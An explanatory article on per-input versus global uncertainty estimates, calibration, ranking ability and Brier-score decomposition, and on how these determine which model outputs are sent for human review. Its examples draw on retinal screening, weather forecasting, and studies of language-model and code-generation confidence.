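# Input-dependent and global uncertainty estimates, and their use in deciding which cases people review

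## What does it mean for uncertainty to depend on the input?

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how wrong a model's output may be. Suppose a model labels photographs of the retina as healthy or diseased, and it labelled 90% of the scans in a test set correctly. Judging by that result alone, a sharp new scan and a blurred one each have a 10% chance of being labelled wrongly, although anyone who saw the two images would probably trust the label on the blurred one less. An estimate that depends on the input might instead be 5% for the sharp scan and 30% for the blurred one. A clinic with time to check only some of its scans could use that difference to decide which ones to check.

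Poor scans are common in practice. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, counted 4,057 ungradable images (20.9%) among 19,408 from Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Infants cooperate poorly when photographed. *DeepQuality improves infant retinopathy screening*, which presents software for grading and enhancing photographs of infants' retinas, found some quality defect in 58.3% of about two million of them, though this is a looser standard than "ungradable".

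### Global and per-input estimates

A global uncertainty estimate is a single figure that applies to every input. For a model that assigns labels, it is usually the error rate on a test set. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, it is often the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error on a test set. A fixed error bar, such as "plus or minus two degrees" on every forecast, is also a global estimate.

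An input-dependent, or per-input, estimate is a function u(x) that returns a figure for the particular input x. In the simplest version, u(x) estimates the probability that the model's label for x is wrong. Per-input and global estimates can describe the same model without contradiction. If four-fifths of the scans are sharp, with a 5% chance of error, and one-fifth are blurred, with a 30% chance, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, the 10% from the test set.

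The score u(x) need not be a probability of error. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran each retinal photograph through a neural network many times, with a random part of the network switched off on each run, and took the standard deviation of the results as the uncertainty. For one diseased eye, every run returned a disease probability of 1.0, so the uncertainty was 0. A second photograph had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly labelled it "healthy" because the average was below the cut-off of 0.5. A third had an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly labelled it "diseased". The 0.27 measures how much the runs disagree, not a 27% chance of error, and whether such disagreement tracks error has to be tested by experiment.

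### Expected error and realised error

The 30% attached to the blurred scan is an expected error, meaning that among many scans like this one, the model would mislabel about three in ten. The realised error is the error on this particular scan, which is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. Nobody observes the expected error of a single case. Each case has only one realised error, which is known only if someone establishes the true answer, for instance through a specialist's examination. Whether the label on the blurred scan turns out to be right or wrong is therefore weak evidence about whether the 30% is accurate.

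The same holds when errors vary in size. Roulston (2005) points out in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* that such predictors give the width of the distribution from which the error will come, not the actual size of the error. If errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute error is √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.8σ. Forecasts with a σ of 2 degrees will then be off by about 1.6 degrees on average, but any one of them may be off by less than a tenth of a degree or by four degrees.

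An uncertainty score could equal the actual error on a case only if the correct answer were already known. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that may decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) define the ideal score as the distance between the model's output and the true relation between inputs and outcomes. They note that this relation is unknown, so a practical system must learn an approximation. Testing the approximation requires comparing scores with actual errors across many cases.

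### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

Statisticians call noise homoscedastic when its size is the same for every input and heteroscedastic when its size varies. A thermometer whose readings scatter by half a degree in any weather has constant noise. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) illustrates varying noise with a model that estimates distances from a photograph. Its estimates should be confident for a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines and very uncertain for a featureless wall. Constant noise is a convenient assumption, and NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, describes statistical forecasting models that make it, in contrast to a set of parallel simulations, which can supply an error estimate for each case.

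Kendall and Gal also separate uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion blur, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about which model is right, and enough data would remove it. If blur has wiped out the small lesions that distinguish an early case of disease from a healthy eye, the uncertainty about that scan is aleatoric. If the scan is sharp but shows a rare condition that never appeared in the training set, the uncertainty is epistemic. For a numerical prediction the two add up, approximately, to a total variance:

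$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \mathrm{Var}_W\left[f_W(x)\right]$$

Here σ²(x) is the noise for input x, and the second term is the spread of the predictions f_W(x) across the parameter settings W that remain plausible after training. The second term can vary with the input even when the first is constant, so a model with constant noise may still produce an uncertainty estimate that depends on the input.

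Kendall and Gal found reasons to model both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They judged aleatoric uncertainty more effective to model with the large datasets usual in computer vision, because that much data removes most of the epistemic uncertainty. But aleatoric uncertainty alone could not identify inputs from outside the training data. In one street scene, the model failed to segment a footpath, and its epistemic uncertainty there was high while its aleatoric uncertainty was not.

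The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the definitions suggest. Hendrickx and colleagues sort the grounds for declining to answer into ambiguity (the model cannot recover the right relation in some region of the inputs) and novelty (the input is too unlike the training examples). Ambiguity covers overlapping classes, which is close to aleatoric uncertainty, but it also covers a model too simple for the task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More data will not fix the straight line's errors, even though they don't come from noise in the observations. They add that classes may overlap only because features are missing. For example, more training images will not restore the lesions hidden in a blurred eye scan, but a second photograph of the same eye might show them. If the training set held few blurred images, the scan may be both ambiguous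 and novel.

### Calibration and ranking ability

Probabilities or error bars are calibrated when they match what is observed over a set of cases. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain this with a retinal classifier like the one above. If the classifier is calibrated, half of the images given a 50% chance of disease should turn out to be diseased, as should 80% of those given an 80% chance. The probabilities also matter below the cut-off, because a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, even though both are labelled "healthy".

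Much of the literature applies the idea to the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the label it has chosen. A scan with a 30% chance of disease gets the label "healthy" with a confidence of 70%, and one minus the confidence, 30%, can serve as u(x). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

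where Ŷ is the chosen label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct.

No finite test set can verify this at every value of p, so testers work with bins. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of equal width, sort the predictions into them by confidence, and compute for each bin the average confidence and the share of correct labels. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal; points below it mean that the model is overconfident, and points above it that it is underconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

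$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is their number, and n is the total. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 scans and its predictions fall into two bins. The 800 predictions in the higher bin have an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.95. The 200 in the lower bin have an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap, which is 0.10 here.

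As Guo and colleagues note, the reliability diagram does not show how many cases lie in each bin, so a large departure from the diagonal may involve only a handful of predictions. The ECE includes those counts but does not show where the gaps are or, because it takes absolute values, their direction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) prints diagrams beside its scores to show calibration across the whole range of confidence.

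Guo and colleagues are best known for finding that a 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate than a small network of a 1998 design but overconfident, with an average confidence well above its accuracy. That finding is now partly out of date. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training methods for calibration, cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer families of image model, MLP-Mixer and Vision Transformers, were highly accurate and well calibrated.

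Ranking ability is a separate property: the degree to which a score places wrong outputs, or badly wrong ones, above correct ones, whatever scale the score uses. For right-or-wrong labels, one can measure it by repeatedly drawing one wrong output and one correct output at random and counting how often the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. A score that gave 0.02 to every mislabelled scan and 0.01 to every other would rank perfectly, though neither number is close to the actual chance of error. Ranking is a natural way to judge the standard deviations of Leibig and colleagues, since they are not presented as probabilities.

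### What an operator can do with a high score

Mitigation here means whatever an operator or the surrounding system does because u(x) is high. Most often a person reviews the case. For example, a specialist reads the blurred scan and confirms or replaces the label. The system may also abstain, leaving the case unlabelled until somebody takes another photograph or orders another test. Hendrickx and colleagues describe such a system as a predictor joined to a rejector. The system outputs the predictor's answer if the rejector accepts the case, and an empty symbol if it does not. They expect the system to perform better on the cases it accepts and to save labour, provided that only a small number of cases need a person.

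When there is no time for review, the system can switch to a safer fallback. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. Kendall and Gal point to a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that the system might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned high uncertainty to that error. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, propose that a detector of abnormal inputs both trigger a fail-safe policy and flag the example for a person.

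### Where the idea comes from

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow considered characters corrupted by worn print or device noise, and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. People who can review only a limited number of cases still face this problem. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he gave a general relation between the two rates and an optimum rejection rule. In its usual form, the rule rejects a case when the probability of its most likely label is too low. Hendrickx and colleagues date the field to 1970, as does *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, while *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates it to 1957. The abstract of the 1957 paper already covers the tradeoff between errors and rejections,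 which favours the earlier date.

Weather forecasters also came to want uncertainty estimates that depend on the input. Roulston recounts that in the 1920s Anders Ångström based probabilistic frost forecasts on the errors of past forecasts. One can refine that method by season or type of weather, but each refinement leaves fewer past cases to average. In the 1960s, meteorologists recognised that the atmosphere is chaotic and that its predictability changes from day to day. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, calls the average of past errors a crude estimate that may not be particularly useful, because the growth of an initial error depends on the state of the atmosphere at the start. Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh (1986) named the goal in the title of their paper, *Forecasting forecast skill*. Roulston quotes a slogan from 1987: "No forecast is complete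 without a forecast of forecast skill!" Forecasting centres responded with ensembles, sets of simulations whose spread indicates the likely error.

In AI safety, the argument is about control. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that human monitors need to know when to trust a deployed system and when to override it, because otherwise they may defer to it unduly and cede too much control. They named calibration as a research direction for this purpose, and thought the harder part would be calibration on data unlike the training data.

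## Why is a calibrated average not enough to decide when to intervene?

A model can be calibrated on average even if it gives every case the same uncertainty estimate, but an operator who can review only some cases needs to know which predictions are more likely to be wrong. A small example shows the difference by changing only the uncertainty estimates while keeping the errors and the number of reviews fixed.

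### Three models with the same errors

Suppose a clinic runs a classifier on 1,000 scans and it mislabels 100 of them. A specialist has time to review 200 scans, and we assume she recognises every error among those she reviews. Three versions of the classifier, A, B and C, assign the same labels and so make the same 100 errors. They differ only in the chance of error they estimate for each scan.

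Model A estimates a 10% chance of error for every scan. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is wrong on 10% of them. But all 1,000 scans have the same priority for review, so the clinic can do no better than pick 200 at random. Those 200 will contain 20 errors on average, and usually between 12 and 28, which leaves about 80 errors unreviewed.

Model B assigns a 40% chance of error to 200 scans, of which it gets 80 wrong, and a 2.5% chance to the other 800, of which it gets 20 wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its average estimate is the same 10%, because 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10. The specialist reviews the 200 scans marked 40% and catches 80 errors. The model was right about the other 120 scans she reviews, and 20 errors remain among the 800 she doesn't see.

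Model C halves all of B's figures, to 20% and 1.25%. It therefore understates the chance of error for every scan, and its expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05. But sorting by C's figures still puts the same 200 scans first, so the specialist again catches 80 errors. A buyer who chose between A and C by calibration alone would pick A and catch a quarter as many errors.

Ranking ability distinguishes A from B and C. The AUROC measures how often a wrong output gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for A, the same as chance, and 0.83 for both B and C.

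### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

Meteorologists have a way to express both properties in one formula. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Here the outcome is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and a lower score is better. Murphy (1973), in *A new vector partition of the probability score*, showed that it splits into three parts:

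$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The model assigns one of K probabilities to each of N cases. It assigns f_k to n_k cases, and a share ō_k of these turn out wrong. The overall error rate is ō.

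Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated model has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how far the error rates of the different groups lie from the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. It doesn't depend on the model's estimates, so it is the same for every model that makes the same errors on the same cases. In the clinic, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

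Model A's reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score is 0.09. Model B's resolution is 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.10)² = 0.0225, which lowers its score to 0.0675. Model C has the same resolution, but its reliability is 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.40)² + 0.8 × (0.0125 − 0.025)², or about 0.0081, which is added to its score as a penalty.

| Model | Stated chance of error | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution (gain) | Brier score | Errors caught in 200 reviews |
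|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 20 on average |
| B | 40% or 2.5% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 80 |
| C | 20% or 1.25% | 0.0081 | 0.0225 | 0.0756 | 80 |

The total ranks the three models sensibly here, but it will not always. A model that gave B's 200 doubtful scans 90% and the rest 50% would score 0.298, more than three times as bad as A, yet its queue would still catch 80 errors. Resolution can also mislead, because it does not depend on which group gets the higher figure. If B's two figures were swapped, so that the 200 doubtful scans got 2.5% and the other 800 got 40%, the resolution would stay at 0.0225, but the specialist would review 200 of the safer 800 scans and catch about five errors.

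Forecasters use the Brier skill score to measure how much a model improves on a constant forecast equal to the overall error rate. The score is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the constant forecast's. Model A is that constant forecast, so its skill is 0. Model B's is 1 − 0.0675/0.09 = 0.25, and Model C's is 0.16.

### A real counterpart to Models A and B

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state the probability that their answers to mathematical problems were correct, and compared several training methods on 1,000 held-out problems. CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method, asks for the probability before the model starts to reason. The team's own method, also called CALIBER, asks both before and after. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods had almost the same expected calibration error, 0.023 for CoCA-lite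 and 0.022 for CALIBER. But CoCA-lite's probabilities were nearly useless for finding wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.508, while CALIBER's were fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.797.

Finlay and colleagues interpret the CoCA-lite result as a sign that its predictions are nearly constant. If a model's confidence always equals its average accuracy, every case falls into one bin, the bin's average confidence matches its accuracy, and the calibration error is close to zero. The Brier scores support this interpretation. CoCA-lite's answers were right 82.8% of the time, so a constant prediction of 82.8% would have scored 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142, and CoCA-lite scored 0.143. CALIBER scored 0.115, compared with 0.150 for a constant prediction. That is a skill of about 0.23, close to Model B's.

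A constant estimate is also calibrated only for the mix of cases it was fitted to. The same CoCA-lite model answered only 4.9% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, and its calibration error there was 0.756. The mathematical results probably make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the team chose each method's training checkpoint by its calibration and AUROC on the same 1,000 problems.

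### What recalibration can change

Doubling Model C's figures turns it into Model B, but a similar correction usually wouldn't improve how Model A ranks cases. Recalibration after training usually means fitting a function g on cases with known answers and reporting g(u(x)) in place of u(x). In most methods g is increasing. If it is strictly increasing, u(x₁) > u(x₂) exactly when g(u(x₁)) > g(u(x₂)), so the cases stay in the same order, and the top 200 and the AUROC don't change.

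*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves the corresponding lemma for language models that score candidate answers so that a system can pick the best. Recalibration can correct the level of these scores, but it doesn't change which candidate ranks first unless candidates are tied. Ties made up 67% of comparisons in that study, but breaking them at random cannot systematically improve accuracy. Model A gives all 1,000 cases the same number, so any function of that number also gives them all the same value.

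Weather forecasters reached the same conclusion. In their guide to checking probability forecasts, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that forecasters can in principle always correct reliability statistically, but adjusting forecasts to match the observed frequencies does not improve resolution.

Two common methods depart from the strict rule. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls but may stay level, so it can merge neighbouring scores into ties, though it cannot swap them. Temperature scaling is subtler. A neural network produces a raw score z_j for each label j and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all of them by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, and the confidence in the top label becomes

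$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \mathrm{top}} e^{-(z_{\mathrm{top}} - z_j)/T}}$$

With two labels, there is only one gap between scores, and a larger gap means higher confidence at any T, so changing T cannot reorder the cases. With three or more labels, confidence depends on several gaps, and changing T alters their effects by different amounts. For example, a network might grade eye disease as absent, mild or severe. On one scan, the top grade's score is 1 above one of the other scores and 10 above the other. On a second scan, it is 1.8 above both. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.731 and 0.752, so the first scan is more doubtful and would be reviewed first. At T = 2 they are 0.620 and 0.552, so the second scan would be reviewed first.

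Such swaps matter very little in practice, according to Rabanser and Papernot (2025). *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares a model's accuracy on the cases it accepts with the accuracy that a perfect ordering would give. In the clinic, a perfect ordering would put all 100 errors among the 200 reviewed scans, leaving 800 correct labels. Model A's 800 are about 90% right and those of B and C are 97.5% right, so the gaps are about 10 percentage points for A and 2.5 for B and C. The paper attributes such gaps to ranking errors, noise that no model can remove, limits on what the model can represent, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. In its experiments on images and text, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a longer treatment of the same analysis, describes the resulting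 change in accuracy on accepted cases as negligible.

Information that the score lacks can improve the order in which cases are reviewed. Suppose the clinic recalibrates Model A separately for sharp and blurred scans. With the error rates given earlier, scans that all had an estimated error rate of 10% now get 30% if blurred and 5% if sharp, so the blurred scans move to the front of the review queue. The new estimate depends on sharpness as well as u(x). *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists recalibration that uses the input's features, ensembles of several models, and other non-monotone scores as ways to change the order. It also suggests when to stop looking for a better one. If nothing can predict the model's mistakes better than its own confidence scores, those scores already give a ranking close to the best achievable.

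### Calibrated confidence in generated code

These ideas are easy to test on language models that write programs, because one can run each program and see whether it passes. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Python tasks. Such a model writes a program in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. They used the average of these probabilities as the model's confidence in the program, along with three related scores: the average over the least confident tenth of the tokens, and two measures of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

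They then recalibrated each score with isotonic regression and, separately, with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps the score to the chance of passing. In each round they fitted the curve on four-fifths of the programs and tested it on the remaining fifth, so no program was used to calibrate its own probability.

Recalibration greatly improved CodeLlama's Brier score, but it turned a badly overconfident model into one very close to Model A. CodeLlama passed only 6.5% of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, which call for many software libraries, although its average confidence was around 95%. Platt scaling cut its Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. A constant forecast of 6.5% would also have scored about 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.061, and the skill of the recalibrated confidence was 0.001. On MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 0.459 to 0.248, again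 with a skill of 0.001. The highest skill for any model, score and method was 0.041.

The raw scores had little ranking ability to preserve. In a separate comparison on MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (164 tasks), Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 uncertainty measures from the generated programs. The best AUROC for each pairing of model and task set ranged from 0.598 to 0.696, and the best measure varied across pairings.

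On BigCodeBench, the confidence ranking was sometimes reversed. CodeLlama's failing programs had an average confidence of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for its passing ones, and none of the programs in its most confident quarter passed. A reviewer who started with the least confident programs would have been checking the ones more likely to pass. The recalibration results suggest the same reversal. For the least confident tenth of CodeLlama's tokens, Platt scaling reached a skill of 0.017 and isotonic regression −0.001. This is probably because Platt's curve can slope downwards, which reverses the ranking, while an isotonic fit constrained to rise can only flatten.

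Confidence estimates with a skill near zero may still be of some use at the extremes. On MBPP+, the 10% of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence passed 65.8% of the time, compared with 46.0% for all its programs, though that 10% was only 38 programs. The same selection did not improve the pass rate for OpenCoder, which had the highest pass rate of the four models on that set.

Average confidence and the ranking of programs by confidence also changed separately during training. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct programs above failing ones, stayed close to 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder also grew more confident in its failures, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. It is not yet known whether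 larger commercial models, or systems that run and repair their own code, behave the same way.

### Temperature scaling and retinal vessels

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested whether calibration improves the choice of what to send to a person for review. The task was to mark every pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. The data came from DRIVE, a public set of 40 photographs, with 16 for training, four for setting thresholds and temperatures, and 20 for testing.

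Maganti compared two ways to estimate uncertainty. The first was Monte Carlo dropout, which Leibig and colleagues used on whole photographs. Maganti ran the network 30 times and measured how much the results differed. The second was test-time augmentation, which ran the same network on six flipped or rotated copies of each photograph, turned the results back to the original orientation, and used their variance as the uncertainty. Test-time augmentation detected errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.722 for dropout, and took a third of the time.

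Temperature scaling then improved no deferral result and left the AUROC at 0.722 and 0.881. The expected calibration error rose slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043 for dropout and from 0.035 to 0.039 for augmentation. That rise deserves little weight, since another passage of the paper gives the dropout error as 0.038 both before and after scaling. The error was already small, and only four photographs were available for fitting the temperature.

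Maganti explains the unchanged AUROC by arguing that scaling is a monotone map, so a pixel that is more uncertain than another before scaling remains so afterwards. The argument holds for each pixel's probability, since there are only two labels, but not necessarily for the variance across six copies. Rescaling each copy's probabilities and recomputing the variance can reverse the order of two pixels. The AUROC figures agree to three decimals, which suggests that the scaling was never applied to the uncertainty maps. If so, the experiment confirms that correcting the probabilities does not change a separately computed uncertainty, but it provides less evidence about what would happen if an operator recomputed the uncertainty from calibrated outputs.

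Changing the order in which pixels were deferred did help. Maganti multiplied each pixel's dropout uncertainty by a factor that is 1 when the predicted probability of a vessel is 0.5 and falls to 0 as that probability approaches 0 or 1. Pixels with high uncertainty and a probability near 0.5 therefore come first. When the system deferred 10% of the pixels, ranking by dropout uncertainty alone cut the error rate among the accepted pixels by 14.7%, and ranking by the combined score cut it by 38.6%.

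Augmentation with a separate threshold for each photograph had the largest effect. Deferring a quarter of the pixels reduced the error rate on the rest from 6.40% to 1.31%, a fall of 79.5%. The share of errors sent to a person works out at about 85%, which is higher because the error rate after deferral is calculated over fewer pixels. No clinician took part, so this is the share of errors that a clinician would have had a chance to correct.

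### Do calibration and good ranking conflict?

Maganti argues that low calibration error conflicts with good deferral, because low calibration error requires errors to be spread evenly across the confidence bins and good deferral requires them to be concentrated. He calls this "a contradiction except in trivial cases".

Model B is a counterexample to this argument, since its calibration error is zero and 80% of its errors lie in 20% of its cases. Calibration requires each bin's error rate to match the rate stated for that bin, so a bin marked 40% must have sixteen times the error rate of a bin marked 2.5%. Any calibrated model that gives at least two different figures must rank cases better than chance, because the cases with the higher figure have a higher error rate. Low calibration error and good ranking also occur together in practice. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER had both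 the lowest calibration error (0.028) and the highest AUROC (0.806) of the methods that Finlay and colleagues compared on mathematics.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that many popular calibration methods made it harder to tell wrong predictions from right ones. They tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 90.8%. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty in the correct label, lowered this to 81.9%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it to 86.9%. Focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the network already finds easy, left it almost unchanged at 90.7%.

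These methods are applied during training, so they produce a different network that orders cases differently, and the rule that monotone maps preserve the ranking does not apply. Zhu and colleagues found that such methods often reduced overconfidence by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy, but increased the overlap in confidence between right and wrong predictions. They proposed training that seeks "flat minima", weight settings at which small changes barely affect the network's errors, and reported that it improved both failure prediction and calibration.

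Later work narrowed the dispute. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) replied that, with suitable techniques, calibration can help to detect failures in certain tasks. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found the harmful effect again on ImageNet, a set of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and extended the finding to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Rabanser and Papernot contrast the 2022 version of the negative finding with a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues in which temperature scaling helped. They argue that whether calibration helps depends on its type and on how it affects the ranking. This seems right, because "calibration" in these papers covers both rescaling a finished model and retraining it, and only retraining can reorder the cases on a large scale, for better or worse.

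A higher AUROC does not guarantee a better review queue. The AUROC averages over all pairs of wrong and right cases, but when the number of reviews is fixed, the result depends only on which cases fall on either side of the cut-off. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from street scenes, in which scores are used to flag regions that the model has labelled wrongly. One score had a slightly higher AUROC than another (0.8420 against 0.8375), but removing the tenth of regions that each score rated most doubtful left a failure rate of 24.7% for the first and 24.5% for the second. Part of this reversal may come from a difference in averaging, because the AUROC pooled all regions while the failure rates gave each image equal weight.

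### Thresholds that depend on costs

All of this assumes the number of reviews is fixed in advance. An operator may instead decide case by case, reviewing a scan whenever the expected harm from a missed error outweighs the effort of a review. Then the size of each scan's estimated error probability matters as much as how the scans rank.

Suppose the clinic counts a missed error as a loss equal to four reviews. It should then review every scan with more than a 25% chance of error. Under Model B, it reviews the 200 scans marked 40%, catches 80 errors and misses 20, for a total loss equal to 200 + 4 × 20 = 280 reviews. Under Model C, no scan exceeds 20%, so the clinic reviews nothing and misses all 100 errors, for a loss equal to 400 reviews. Model C's ranking worked well with a fixed queue, but the clinic can't use it with this threshold until someone corrects the scale of the probabilities.

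A clinic relying on Model C's figures would also underestimate how many errors it was letting through. The figures for the 800 unreviewed scans imply 10 errors, but the true number is 20. Both faults disappear once the clinic has enough checked cases to learn that C's figures should be doubled. Model A's figures need no correction, but under the same costs they too lead the clinic to review nothing.

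## How do models produce uncertainty that varies with the input?

The clinic example gave the three models' chances of error, but in practice someone has to compute them. Different methods use different signs that an error is likely, such as a spread of predictions or an unfamiliar input, and each method misses errors that occur without its sign.

### The probability of the chosen label

For a classifier, the cheapest score is one minus its confidence. An alternative that uses the probabilities of all the labels is the prediction entropy, which Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, define as

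$$H[p(x)] = -\sum_{c} p_c(x) \log p_c(x)$$

Here p_c(x) is the probability of label c. The entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. Both scores put cases in the same order when there are two labels, but the orders can differ when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). Probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have a higher entropy, 1.44 bits, even though their top label is more probable.

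Both scores rise when an input resembles training examples of more than one class, but they can stay low when it resembles none. The gaps between a network's raw scores determine its confidence, and these gaps can keep growing as an input moves away from the boundary between classes, even where there are no training examples. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) warn in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* that neural networks often assign high confidence even to inputs far outside their training data.

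### A mean and a variance from one network

A network that predicts a quantity normally outputs one number, with no probability attached. Mean-variance estimation adds a second output, so that the network returns both a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, give the usual training loss, which treats the true value y as a draw from a normal distribution:

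$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The last term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the middle term penalises a large variance. Suppose a prediction is off by 2. Without the constant, the loss is 2.00 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which here is 4. The network can't predict the exact error on a single case, so its best output is the average squared error for inputs like x.

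A fixed error bar is the special case in which σ² must be the same for every input. The average loss over the training set is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Whatever the value of σ², the best μ(x) is the one with the smallest MSE, which is ordinary least-squares training. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = MSE. The best constant σ is therefore the root-mean-square error, the same global estimate that a test set would supply.

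The variance output rises on inputs that resemble training cases with large errors, so it mostly captures noise in the data. Tan and colleagues point out that it does not measure uncertainty about the network's weights. In their tests on simulated atoms and molecules, it was effective only for inputs similar to the training data.

Deep evidential regression is meant to estimate both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the model. The network outputs its prediction along with three other numbers, ν, α and β. The noise is β/(α − 1), and the model uncertainty is that noise divided by ν, or β/(ν(α − 1)). ν works roughly like a count of the evidence behind the prediction. Tan and colleagues did not find evidential regression the preferable method on any of their three data sets. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* cites a more favourable study, in which evidential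 regression with a rescaled output gave trustworthy estimates of how strongly molecules bind to catalysts.

### Disagreement between several predictions

A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is their average, f̄(x), and its uncertainty is their variance:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right)^2$$

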